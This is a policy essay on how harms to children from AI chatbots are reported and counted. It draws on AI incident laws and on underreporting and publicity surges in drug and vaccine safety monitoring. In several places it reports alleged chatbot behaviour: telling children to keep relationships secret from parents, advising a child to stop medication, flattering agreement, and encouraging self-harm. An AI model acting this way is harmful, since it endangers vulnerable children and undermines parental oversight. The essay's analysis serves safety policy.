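Laws on the most advanced AI models impose stronger reporting duties, but mostly for much larger disasters. California's SB 53 requires developers of these models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. One person's death can qualify if it results from theft of the model or from the developer losing control of it. The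 suicide of a child who had confided in a chatbot for months would ordinarily not qualify. Members of the public can also submit reports, but only about the same kinds of incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours but has a similar focus on catastrophic harm. Neither law is likely to create a record of what happened to an individual child.

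Under the EU AI Act, serious incidents include those that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death or serious harm to their health, so serious harm to one child is enough. Whether anyone must report the incident depends on the product. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. That duty could cover a death linked to a leading chatbot, but it might not apply to a companion app built on a smaller model.

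Providers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. This category includes some educational uses, such as grading students, but providing companionship does not in itself make a system high-risk. Providers must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within 10 if someone has died. They must report most incidents once they have established that the system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did, but for a death, suspicion of a causal link is enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in many cases to as late as December 2027.

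The Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority, but only about a suspected breach of the Act. A parent would have to connect the child's experience to a legal rule, which is harder than describing what happened. Dai and colleagues note that policies of this kind call for public feedback without working out how a reporting system would operate.

### A federal bill with no duty to report incidents

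The *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0*, which U.S. Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim introduced in July 2026, would regulate companion chatbots without requiring companies to report incidents to the government. Operators of companionship apps would have to notify a parent when a child expressed suicidal thoughts. The Federal Trade Commission would publish an annual report on compliance and "any observed risks", and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would study adverse outcomes such as self-harm and emotional dependency, but both agencies would have to find their own evidence.

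The bill could also make investigations harder. It would let children delete their conversation history and would stop companionship apps from keeping a memory of earlier conversations with them, except where the operator needs the information to comply with the bill. These are reasonable privacy protections, but the transcript might be gone by the time a parent noticed a problem. A rule like California's would help only if the operator learned of the harm before the child deleted the conversation. Legislators could let children remove a conversation from their own account while the operator briefly kept a sealed copy, though this would weaken their privacy.

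### Voluntary collectors

Some people have started collecting accounts of chatbot harm without a law requiring it. The Human Line Project, a support group, gathers accounts from people who believe that chatbots contributed to their delusions or other mental health crises, and from their relatives. Étienne Brisson founded it in 2025 after a chatbot-related crisis affected someone close to him. People who come forward to a support group can get support in return, which a government form does not offer. But they have usually already concluded that a chatbot was involved, so the group is less likely to hear from a parent who has noticed only that a child has stopped sleeping. The group also cannot make an operator hand over transcripts or disclose which model version was in use.

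State attorneys general also hear from parents. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies about harmful chatbot behaviour. The Assembly committee's analysis lists some of the parents' reports in the letter, including that chatbots told children to hide romantic relationships from their parents and that one told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication. The attorneys general asked companies to log incidents and corrective measures publicly, publish summary statistics on complaints about sycophancy, and make sure their complaint channels worked. Companies could decline these requests.

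Voluntary projects on other technologies have had mixed results. Dai and colleagues discuss RegretsReporter, a browser extension that Mozilla used to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. The study found that YouTube's recommendations led to a disproportionate share of the regretted videos, and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which collects data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, had more success, as its statistics helped drivers organise and led to legislation.

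These projects often lack secure funding. Many depend on foundation grants, and some close, as the once-praised browser extension UberCheats did. A voluntary collector of reports about children should arrange for another organisation to take over its records if it closes, because a slow-developing harm may become visible only after several years.

### The dispute over mandatory reporting

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants Congress to require adverse event reporting for mental health chatbots, with rigorous standards for tools that children and adolescents use. Its letters to members of Congress are dated 22 April, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *AMA urges federal oversight of mental health chatbots*. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can't wait*, Whyte, the association's chief executive, argues that a single approval cannot establish that these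 systems are safe because they change after launch. He says developers should have to track how their products perform and report serious incidents. According to Medical Economics, the AMA also wrote in the letters that a chatbot can move from casual conversation to something like therapy within one session, and that a disclaimer should not be enough to avoid regulatory review.

The AMA's proposed duty would apply only to products marketed for mental health. If a general chatbot can become a mental health chatbot halfway through a conversation, as the AMA also says, that duty will miss many relevant incidents. It would be better to tie the duty to the outcome, however the product is marketed.

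Competition provides another argument for making reporting compulsory. An operator that publishes its incidents will look worse than a rival that stays silent, even if its own product is safer. A common reporting requirement removes that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers.

Industry groups objected mainly to parts of SB 1119 other than the incident channel. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of the June version, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the definition of psychological harm, the audits, the risk assessments and the penalties. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243. ITIF opposes vague definitions of harm and favours industry standards, but it describes SB 243's annual reports without objecting to them. Several of these criticisms would still apply to a mandatory reporting law.

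The Chamber's coalition called the standard for psychological harm "nearly impossible to interpret or implement" because children vary so much in development and resilience. ITIF adds that vague duties could lead cautious companies to block helpful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Both concerns are reasonable, but a mandatory duty could avoid much of the problem by covering only outcomes that staff can recognise, such as a death, a suicide attempt or a hospital admission, while public channels continued to accept any suspicion of harm. The duty should not apply merely because a child mentioned suicide, since that would give operators a reason to end those conversations, including the ones that help.

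The coalition also warned that forcing companies to disclose confidential analyses could make their staff less candid and invite lawsuits. A regulator could receive individual reports in confidence and publish only totals and safety findings. Legislators could also specify that filing a report is not an admission of fault. The published totals would need to identify the product and the type of harm so that parents and researchers could check whether the regulator had missed a pattern.

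TechNet argued that there was no record yet of whether SB 243 works, and that two laws with different standards would confuse operators. The second objection is fair, and a single form that satisfied both laws would help. But the lack of evidence is partly a reason to collect reports. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, made a stronger case on cost, arguing that audits and annual risk assessments would burden small firms disproportionately. A duty to report serious outcomes should cost a company much less if it has none to report. Exempting small companies altogether would be risky, because a companion app with few staff may have many child users.

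ITIF's privacy objection to a federal bill that would collect logs of children's conversations is harder to answer. ITIF points out that some children discuss their health or sexuality with a chatbot because they do not feel safe doing so at home. A report could contain coded facts and leave the transcript with the operator unless an investigator needed it. But a child could still be harmed if parents read the conversation during an investigation. The rules would need to let investigators withhold material from parents, just as Adam's Law already allows crisis warnings to be withheld when they would put the child at risk of serious harm.

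A reporting duty that depends on what the operator knows also discourages companies from looking for harm. A company that looks carefully will have more to report than one that avoids looking, which can truthfully report nothing. Requiring operators to monitor every conversation would solve this but greatly reduce privacy. A more limited rule could treat an operator as knowing about any harm described in a complaint it has received, even if its staff haven't read the complaint. Operators would then have a reason to read complaints, although harms that nobody complained about would still go unreported.

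## Why most harms are never reported

Underreporting is the share of real incidents that never reach the reporting system. Experience with drug safety suggests that this share is large, even when trained professionals see the harm and have a form for reporting it.

### How much goes unreported in medicine

To measure underreporting, researchers need a second, more thorough count of the same harm. For example, they might examine every patient on a hospital ward for drug reactions, then check how many of those reactions were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

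Across that range, the number of reactions per report varies ninefold. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for about 17 reactions. At 82% it stands for between five and six, and at 98% it stands for 50. A regulator with 100 reports therefore can't use a standard multiplier to estimate the total, which could be anywhere from about 560 reactions to 5,000.

The 94% figure is also old. It comes from studies dating from 2006 or before, when few people reported online and most reports came from professionals. *Sins and Risks in Underreporting Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Due, 2024) counted more than 2,000 citations of the review, but later reviews have mostly examined why people do not report and have taken the rate from earlier work.

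People report severe harm more fully than mild harm, and vaccines give the clearest evidence of this in children. Rosenthal and Chen (1995) found that the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 68% of the cases of polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, but under 1% of the rashes that followed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, by Miller, McNeil and colleagues, recounts those results and adds estimates for two other severe events: anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. VAERS received 13% to 76% of anaphylaxis cases and 12% to 64% of Guillain-Barré cases, depending on the vaccine. For anaphylaxis, it received 21% of cases after the chickenpox vaccine and 25% after MMR.

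Miller and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing the rate of reports in VAERS by the rate in a network of healthcare organisations that links vaccinations to medical records. After the 2009 swine flu vaccine, the network had 6.08 Guillain-Barré cases per million doses. VAERS had 3.35 per million among men in the US military and 0.93 among civilian men of the same ages, so it captured 55% of military cases and 15% of civilian ones. They suggest that a military reporting policy may explain the difference. Some of the other estimates are fragile. The 64% figure, for a vaccine against human papillomavirus, depends on a single case in the network, and a second case would have halved it.

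Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of severe skin reactions were reported. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* found that doctors and others in Spain's Valencia region reported about 27.5% of the Guillain-Barré cases that followed COVID-19 vaccination.

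The reference count used to measure underreporting can also be incomplete. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders*, compared Yellow Cards with English-language hospital coding for 20 types of reaction. The number of Yellow Cards ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital records, and from 7% to 168% for fatal reactions. A figure above 100% means that the hospital records must have missed cases or classified them differently. When the reference count misses cases, a study underestimates underreporting.

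Reports of harm from children's AI products will probably follow a similar pattern. A reporting system might record enough of the suicide attempts to be useful, but its count of children who lost sleep or withdrew from friends could be as incomplete as the count of rashes after MMR vaccination.

### The reasons doctors and patients give

In 1976 W.H.W. Inman, a pioneer of pharmacovigilance, listed the "deadly sins" that keep doctors from reporting adverse drug reactions, and later researchers added to the list. Most of these reasons have close equivalents among people who might report harm from an AI product.

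| Reason | In a doctor | In someone who could report an AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Believes that only safe drugs reach the market | A parent assumes that a toy on sale in a shop has passed safety tests |
| Ignorance | Does not know how to report, or what counts | A teenager has never heard of anywhere to report a chatbot |
| Lethargy | Puts it off | A teacher means to do it after exams |
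| Indifference | Thinks one case adds nothing | A teenager assumes the company already knows |
| Insecurity | Cannot tell whether the drug was responsible | A parent cannot tell whether the app or a lost friendship made the child unhappy |
| Diffidence | Fears looking foolish over a mere suspicion | A boy expects people to laugh at him for being upset by a chatbot |
| Guilt | Feels ashamed of having harmed a patient | A mother chose the app herself |
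| Fear | Worries about a lawsuit | A school worries about liability for a product it licensed |
| Ambition | Saves the case for a publication | A researcher holds back transcripts until a paper is out |

Ignorance and lethargy are the reasons studies most often find for health professionals not reporting adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies and found ignorance in 86% of them and lethargy in 85%. These percentages are shares of studies, although Due treats them as shares of missed reports. Within the studies, an average of 38% of respondents gave ignorance as a reason and 33% gave lethargy.

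A Dutch project tested this more directly by asking doctors about particular reactions they had not reported. In *Medical students as adverse drug event managers*, student teams looked for reactions in patients and sent reports to the national centre. The attending doctors agreed that every one was worth reporting. When asked why they had not reported 56 of the cases themselves, they gave 146 reasons. About half fell into the category of excuses, which includes lack of time, and 23% were indifference, while no doctor mentioned lawsuits.

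Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies on the question, ten of which identified ignorance as a reason. Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's job, or saw no point once they had recovered. Patients with more education were more likely to report. In 2014, patients sent only 9% of all reports.

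Patients' reports are still worth having because patients describe how a reaction affects daily life, while professionals give more clinical detail. When an AI product harms a child, changes in daily life may be most of the evidence. For example, a father can report that his daughter no longer eats with the family long before a doctor has anything to diagnose.

### What keeps a child from telling anyone

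A harmful chatbot conversation may go unreported because, unlike most drug reactions, it can feel helpful. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. About 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 92% of those called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The paper warns that these ratings may reflect flattery more than good advice. A boy whose companion app agrees that all his friends are against him might well rate it very helpful.

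Of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 63% had told nobody about it, 28% had told a friend, and 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Those who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor were no more likely to have told anyone about the chatbot, though this comparison involves fewer than 200 people and is imprecise.

The effects of these two obstacles multiply. If 16% of harmed children told an adult, and those adults reported 6% of what they heard, as in Hazell and Shakir's median study, about one case in 100 would reach the system. This is only an illustration, since telling someone about advice is different from telling them about harm, and adults will notice some injuries without being told. But it shows why a form aimed only at parents would miss so many cases.

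Shame probably keeps some children from reporting sexual or romantic conversations. Others may stay quiet because they expect a parent to confiscate their phone. Age limits can also discourage reporting. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, examined 25 popular chatbots and found that 13 set a minimum age of 18. A 15-year-old who reports one of these has to admit to breaking its rules. Only nine of the 25 had any procedure for checking age, and the paper counted typing in a date of birth as a check. Eleven did not require users to sign in, so the operator might not know that a report came from a child, or be able to find the conversation later.

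Unlike a drug, an AI product can also discourage reporting. If a chatbot tells a child to keep a romantic relationship secret, as some parents have alleged, it makes a report less likely when one is most needed. The parent may never see the chat unless the child shows it to them or a parental alert works.

### The survey of 3,466 adolescents

A survey avoids some of these obstacles by asking children directly. Hinduja and Patchin's nationally representative survey asked Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful interaction, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. Nearly a third said a chatbot had made them uncomfortable by asking for personal information, 23% had felt manipulated or pressured, and 17% said a chatbot had shared false information about them.

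The survey's main figure, that 47.1% reported at least one harm, is easy to misread because the university describes it both as a share of the teenagers surveyed and as "nearly half of users". *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives it as a share of users, which is probably right. Only 60.2% of the sample had ever used a chatbot, so if 47.1% of the whole sample had reported a harm, that would be 78% of users. If 47.1% is a share of users, about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed reported a harm.

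In a population of 20 million American teenagers, that would be about 5.7 million people. By May 2026, the AI Incident Database contained about 1,500 incidents, covering AI harms of every kind to people of any age. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an intrusive question from a chatbot is often only a hazard. A fairer comparison uses the survey's 14.7% figure for encouragement to self-harm, which represents about 1.8 million teenagers if it is also a share of users. Even if only one in 1,000 of them had a real experience that led to suspected harm, that would be about 1,800 incidents, more than the whole database contains.

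The survey cannot establish the true number, though, because nobody compared the answers with transcripts. A teenager might count as a harm a line from a horror story they had asked the chatbot to write, or a reply they had deliberately provoked. Careless or joking respondents can especially distort the figures for rare answers. If 3% of the sample ticked every harm for fun, they would account for a fifth of the 14.7%. Boys and heterosexual teenagers reported many of the harms at higher rates. The researchers call the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive, because earlier work had found higher online risks among LGBTQ+ youth.

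Other results from the same survey are also high. About 49% of users, or roughly 30% of all the teenagers surveyed, said they had turned to chatbots for emotional or mental health support, compared with 12% in McClain and colleagues' survey of the same age group. Different question wording could explain much of that gap. Self-report can also undercount harm, since a child who does not recognise manipulation will not report it.

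Clinical records give a far lower figure. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues (2026), who searched psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 cases, fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients, in which chatbot use had caused harm, such as reinforcing delusions or mania. The search could find a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and the clinician wrote it down. Olsen and colleagues also looked for much more serious harm than most of the survey's 13 categories describe, so the two results do not contradict each other.

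### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing a first catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a charity has records of 200 incidents and a regulator has records of 150, with 30 incidents on both lists. Together they know of 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 incidents. The charity has 30 of the regulator's 150, or 20%. If the regulator's list is a fair sample of all incidents, the charity should have about 20% of the total as well. Its 200 incidents would then be 20% of 1,000. The general formula is

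N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists, m is the number of incidents on both, and N is the estimated total. Here it gives 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000, so 680 incidents are on neither list. With only 30 matches, chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 700 to 1,300.

The formula assumes that an incident's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. In practice, the two sources will tend to catch the same cases. When a child is admitted to hospital, people call the charity and report to the regulator, but they do neither when a child quietly stops sleeping. If this raised the overlap from 30 to 60, the estimate would fall to 500, even though the number of real incidents had not changed.

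Incidents that nobody discloses cause the same error. If another 1,000 children were harmed and told no one, they would appear on neither list and change none of the three numbers in the formula. The estimate would stay at 1,000 when the true number was 2,000. Most of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey had told nobody about their conversations, so an estimate for chatbot harms is best read as a minimum.

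Two problems can instead push the estimate up. Parents who have complained to an operator may feel they have done enough and not tell the regulator, which makes the overlap too small. Staff may also miss that two records describe the same child. If they missed ten of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise to 1,500.

The method has worked on vaccines. Miller and colleagues report that a 2001 study used it to estimate that VAERS had received reports of 47% of the cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, that followed rotavirus vaccination. California could try it on chatbots once operators and the Attorney General both have reporting channels, if someone had permission to match the records. Analysts should estimate severe and mild incidents separately, because combining cases with very different reporting rates is one of the main reasons the total comes out too low.

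### What might bring in more reports

Most of the evidence on how to increase reporting comes from medicine, and much of it is people saying what would make them report. In *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals*, a 2013 survey of about 1,300 health professionals in Uganda, 68% said they would report if there were an easier method, though they may not do so if given one.

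A report button inside the chat would be the easiest way to report harm. A child could press it without finding a website or telling a parent, and the operator could attach the conversation and the model version automatically. Some children already take their problems to chatbots. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, found that 29% of the 9- to 17-year-olds it surveyed in 2025 had used one for guidance or information. But the button would not help a child who sees no harm in the conversation, and a talking toy may have no screen for it. Its reports would also go to the operator first. Reiter notes that companies treat user feedback as commercially sensitive, so the button should send a copy to an outside body.

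The wording of the form probably matters too. In the Ugandan survey, 64% of these trained professionals said they would report a reaction only if they were sure the drug had caused it. Children are likely to be at least as hesitant if a form asks what the chatbot "caused". The form could instead ask what the chatbot said, what happened afterwards and whether the child is safe now, in words a ten-year-old can read. Designers should test it with children and measure how many finish it, which is a stronger test than measuring trust alone. *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* (Charles, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated users' trust in a prototype that helps adolescents with online harms, but a child can trust a tool and still not report anything through it.

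The case for anonymous reports is stronger for children than for doctors. Only six of the 65 studies García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed mentioned confidentiality as a reason for not reporting, and 19 mentioned legal worries. A teenager who is ashamed of a sexual conversation, or who lied about their age, has more to hide. But staff cannot ask an anonymous reporter for missing details or offer help to a child in danger, and they will struggle to spot duplicate reports. Giving each reporter a private code would solve part of this, because the child could use it to return, answer questions and read replies without giving a name.

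Schools and clinics can report harms that children don't report themselves. Nagata and colleagues recommend that paediatricians ask adolescents why they use AI and how much they rely on it emotionally, as well as how often they use it. Asking will reveal more cases, but professionals may still not report them, as happened with the life-threatening skin reactions in Canada. García-Abeijon and colleagues found that workshops and lectures raised reporting, but the effect faded, so they advise repeating them. In the Dutch project, student teams sent in reports that busy doctors had judged worthwhile but never written, which suggests that it helps to make reporting a particular person's job. A school could give the task to a counsellor or safeguarding lead, though a result from medical practice may not carry over to schools.

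Giving reporters feedback is inexpensive, and some evidence suggests that it would encourage reporting. Only six of the 65 studies mentioned lack of feedback, but in those six an average of 29% of respondents gave it as a reason for not reporting. In Uganda, 45% did not know how the information in a report was used. Indifference was also common among the Dutch doctors, and it is hard to overcome if reporters never hear that a report made a difference. At a minimum, a child or parent should get an acknowledgement, a plain account of what happens next and, later, a message if the product changed. A teenager who gets an automatic thank-you and no follow-up could easily decide not to report again.

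## Surges in reports after news coverage and lawsuits

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, lawsuits or official warnings rather than by an increase in harm. It has happened repeatedly with drugs and vaccines. It is likely to happen with children's AI products too, because much of what the public knows about chatbot harm comes from news stories about lawsuits.

Suppose reports about a companion app rise from 20 a month to 200. An update may have made the app more dangerous, or ten times as many children may be using it, each at the same risk as before. A new law may have forced the operator to forward complaints it used to keep, or parents may have learned from a television programme where to report. The monthly count looks the same in each case, and several of these changes can happen at once. Reporting habits also change gradually. *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance*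 shows that French patients' reports increased between 2011 and 2020, even excluding reports about the two products that caused a peak in 2017.

### Eltroxin in New Zealand

Eltroxin is a brand of thyroxine, a hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. About 70,000 New Zealanders took thyroxine, and for years Eltroxin was the only brand the government paid for. In 2007 the manufacturer changed the tablet's inactive ingredients, size and colour but kept the active ingredient. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about thyroxine between 1973 and the change, and it received more than 1,400 in the 18 months afterward.

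Of the first 663 reports, 622 arrived after newspapers and television covered patients' complaints in mid-June 2008, according to the centre's analysis, Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change*. Reports peaked at 492 in September and fell to 21 in November, after officials announced that they were approving another brand. Three regions where local newspapers covered the story heavily had 22% of the population and 41% of the reports, while Auckland, which had less media coverage, had 31% of the population and 16% of the reports.

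In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared adverse event reports from the month before and the month after each of three television stories. The median number of adverse events reported per day rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second. After the third it rose from 12 to 15.5, which could be chance. Reports of symptoms named on air increased most, and after the second story they were the only ones to increase significantly. Some viewers may have experienced a nocebo effect, in which expecting a side effect brings on a symptom, and others may have recognised a symptom they already had, but the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

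Independent tests found that the new tablets delivered the same amount of thyroxine on average, but as many as 5% of patients, or about 3,500 people, could have had a stronger or weaker effect from them. There were fewer reports than that, so the size of the surge does not prove that most reporters were mistaken. The symptoms are better evidence that they were, because about half, such as eye pain and itching, are not typical of thyroid problems.

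The monitoring centre concluded that there was a real problem. Patients described similar symptoms, mostly in their own words, and some had blood tests showing low thyroid function. Ninety-two reports described improvement after stopping the new tablets, and 30 described symptoms that returned when the patient restarted the tablets. Such a return is usually strong evidence, but these patients knew which tablet they were taking, so their expectations could have produced the same result. The 41 reports that arrived in the eight months or so before the June coverage are harder to attribute to the media, and they were almost three times as many as the centre had received in the previous three decades.

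### Levothyrox in France

France had a much larger surge after Merck changed the inactive ingredients of Levothyrox, another brand of the same hormone, in March 2017. About 2.2 million people took the new tablets. Patients began reporting in large numbers through a government website in August 2017. By mid-April 2018, France's regional drug safety centres had recorded 31,411 reports, equal to about 1.4% of users, according to *Enquête officielle (3ème présentation) LEVOTHYROX* (2018), an inquiry for the French medicines agency (ANSM). Staff at the Nice centre reviewed 1,544 patient reports from 2017, and 1,372 concerned Levothyrox, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*.

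The symptoms, which included fatigue, headaches, insomnia and muscle pain, were like those reported with the old tablets, and only their frequency was unexpected. The inquiry confirmed that switching could upset the thyroid balance of a small number of patients. But many others had the same symptoms with normal thyroid results, and investigators could not explain why. After three rounds of analysis, they concluded that even a very large number of reports could no longer help them make progress.

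Researchers therefore used national health records to compare people on the new tablets in 2017 with people on the old ones a year earlier (ANSM, *Levothyrox et médicaments à base de lévothyroxine*, 2019). EPI-PHARE's *Consequences of switching to the new Levothyrox formula in France* reports no increase in deaths, hospital stays, sick leave of a week or more, or use of drugs for the symptoms patients had described. A health ministry press release (DGS, 2018) reports about 360,000 extra medical consultations, a rise of 2%. The new tablets therefore probably did not cause widespread serious illness. But health records would not show tiredness that a patient put up with, and the extra consultations could reflect symptoms, worry or both.

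A fourth inquiry, ANSM's *Enquête officielle sur les spécialités à base de Lévothyroxine* (2020), found that the monthly rate of serious reports had fallen by 90%, while the number of users had barely changed. The drop could be due to fading publicity, or to patients who had reacted badly switching to the other brands that were now available. Investigators could assess the progress of 49 patients who changed brand after serious reactions, and 39 of them recovered or improved. Some complaints were probably justified, though relief at stopping a tablet they distrusted may also have helped these patients.

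### Lawsuits and autism reports in VAERS

Lawsuits can increase reports by attracting publicity, and because lawyers report their clients' cases or encourage clients to do so. *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Reporting Source* (Goodman and Nordin, 2006) found a marked rise in VAERS reports connected with litigation. These included most of the recent reports that mentioned thimerosal, a mercury-based vaccine preservative, and many of the reports of autism. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. An analyst who looked only at yearly counts of autism reports could have mistaken legal activity for growing harm.

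A reporting system for AI products should accept reports connected with lawsuits and record the connection. A family's lawyer may have the full transcript, which few other reporters can provide.

### What news counts show about chatbot harm

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reports on a Google News search for stories about people whose mental health had deteriorated in connection with chatbot use. The search found 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, that described only 36 cases.

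Of the articles, 21 were about minors and 35 were about adults under 65. Among the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 described a psychiatric hospital stay. The outcome was fatal in 19 of the 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of the 35 articles about adults for which the researchers recorded severity. These figures are shares of articles, although the paper's abstract presents several of them as shares of cases. If ten newspapers cover one boy's death and one covers a girl's recovery, 91% of the articles are about a death, even though one of the two children survived.

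The evidence in the articles was mostly one-sided. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, family testimony in eight, and a police or medical report in one. Only four of the 71 articles acknowledged another possible explanation for the harm. Of the 45 articles with recorded information on legal action, 42 mentioned lawsuits. A lawsuit gives journalists named people and documents to quote, so deaths that lead to lawsuits probably receive far more coverage than a child's lost sleep or withdrawal from friends.

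Researchers can also count the same cases again when they review earlier work. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes its material as 35 cases, but one "case" is Chung and colleagues' entire review, another is the Danish study of 38 psychiatric patients, and a third is a survey of 1,004 students. Anyone adding up cases from several such reviews could count one death many times.

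A monitor that counts articles can show a surge on a day when nobody was newly harmed. The OECD monitor's record *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms Among Minors, Prompting Industry Response* (2025) groups eight articles, all dated 31 October 2025. Two are the same article on different websites. Three cover improvements to ChatGPT, and another warns about sharing personal data with it. Grouping them as one incident is better than counting eight, but the incident is still dated by when the articles appeared.

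### The jump in AI-related CyberTipline reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for child sexual exploitation. Technology companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material they find on their services. NCMEC received about 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

Most of the 2025 increase came from Amazon. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the company had sent the vast majority of that year's AI-related reports after scanning data it had collected to train AI models. Amazon said it removed the material before training. NCMEC said the reports included too little information about where the material came from for investigators to act on them.

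This surge came from a company that began reporting in bulk, not from publicity. The label "AI-related" covered both abuse material in training data and images that people had made with AI. Both are serious, but the total does not measure how many children AI systems harmed, or whether that number rose.

The same could happen with chatbots if an operator started forwarding every conversation that its software flagged for self-harm. A reporting system should count automated detections separately from reports by people, and publish its totals with and without the largest reporter. It should also require enough detail to investigate each report, such as the product, the date and a way to find the original conversation.

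### A phase model for noisy counts

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, try to correct incident counts for publicity and growth in use. Their model borrows from epidemic monitoring, in which officials often have to act on incomplete figures. It places each type of harm in one of six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
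2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents are growing faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: incidents are steady at a high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls are working.

The model first adjusts for the delay between an event and its report, then divides the count by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. It estimates how much of the remaining variation follows public attention, measured by Google searches, and removes that part. It then assigns a phase based on the level and trend of what is left. The adjustment for attention could remove too much, because a real cluster of harm also makes people search for news about it.

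Self-driving cars provided a good test, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the media. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers also assigned a phase to each month from each source. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore

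(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Media-based counts were almost useless for identifying the phase.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the phase and treat the model as one source of evidence. To show how, they read the database's records and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. The exercise is weak support for expert judgement because they did it themselves and already had the collision data. They also assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, which would be unsafe to assume of chatbots, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed.

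Their second case study, on deepfakes, also depended on judgement. Under the six-phase rules, recent deepfake incidents counted as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers chose "endemic and unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. That is reasonable, but another panel could have decided differently.

A regulator could use the phases to explain which harms to children it is investigating first. To do this, it would need direct reports and regular figures from operators on how many children use each product. If it relied only on news counts, "rapid expansion" might just mean that more journalists were covering the subject.

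### Tests for stimulated reporting

The most useful test is to plot reports by event date as well as report date. Suppose a family sues an operator on 1 March and 400 reports arrive that month. If the events are spread over the previous two years, publicity probably prompted most of the reports. If 300 of the reports describe conversations in the ten days after an update on 15 February, analysts should investigate the update immediately.

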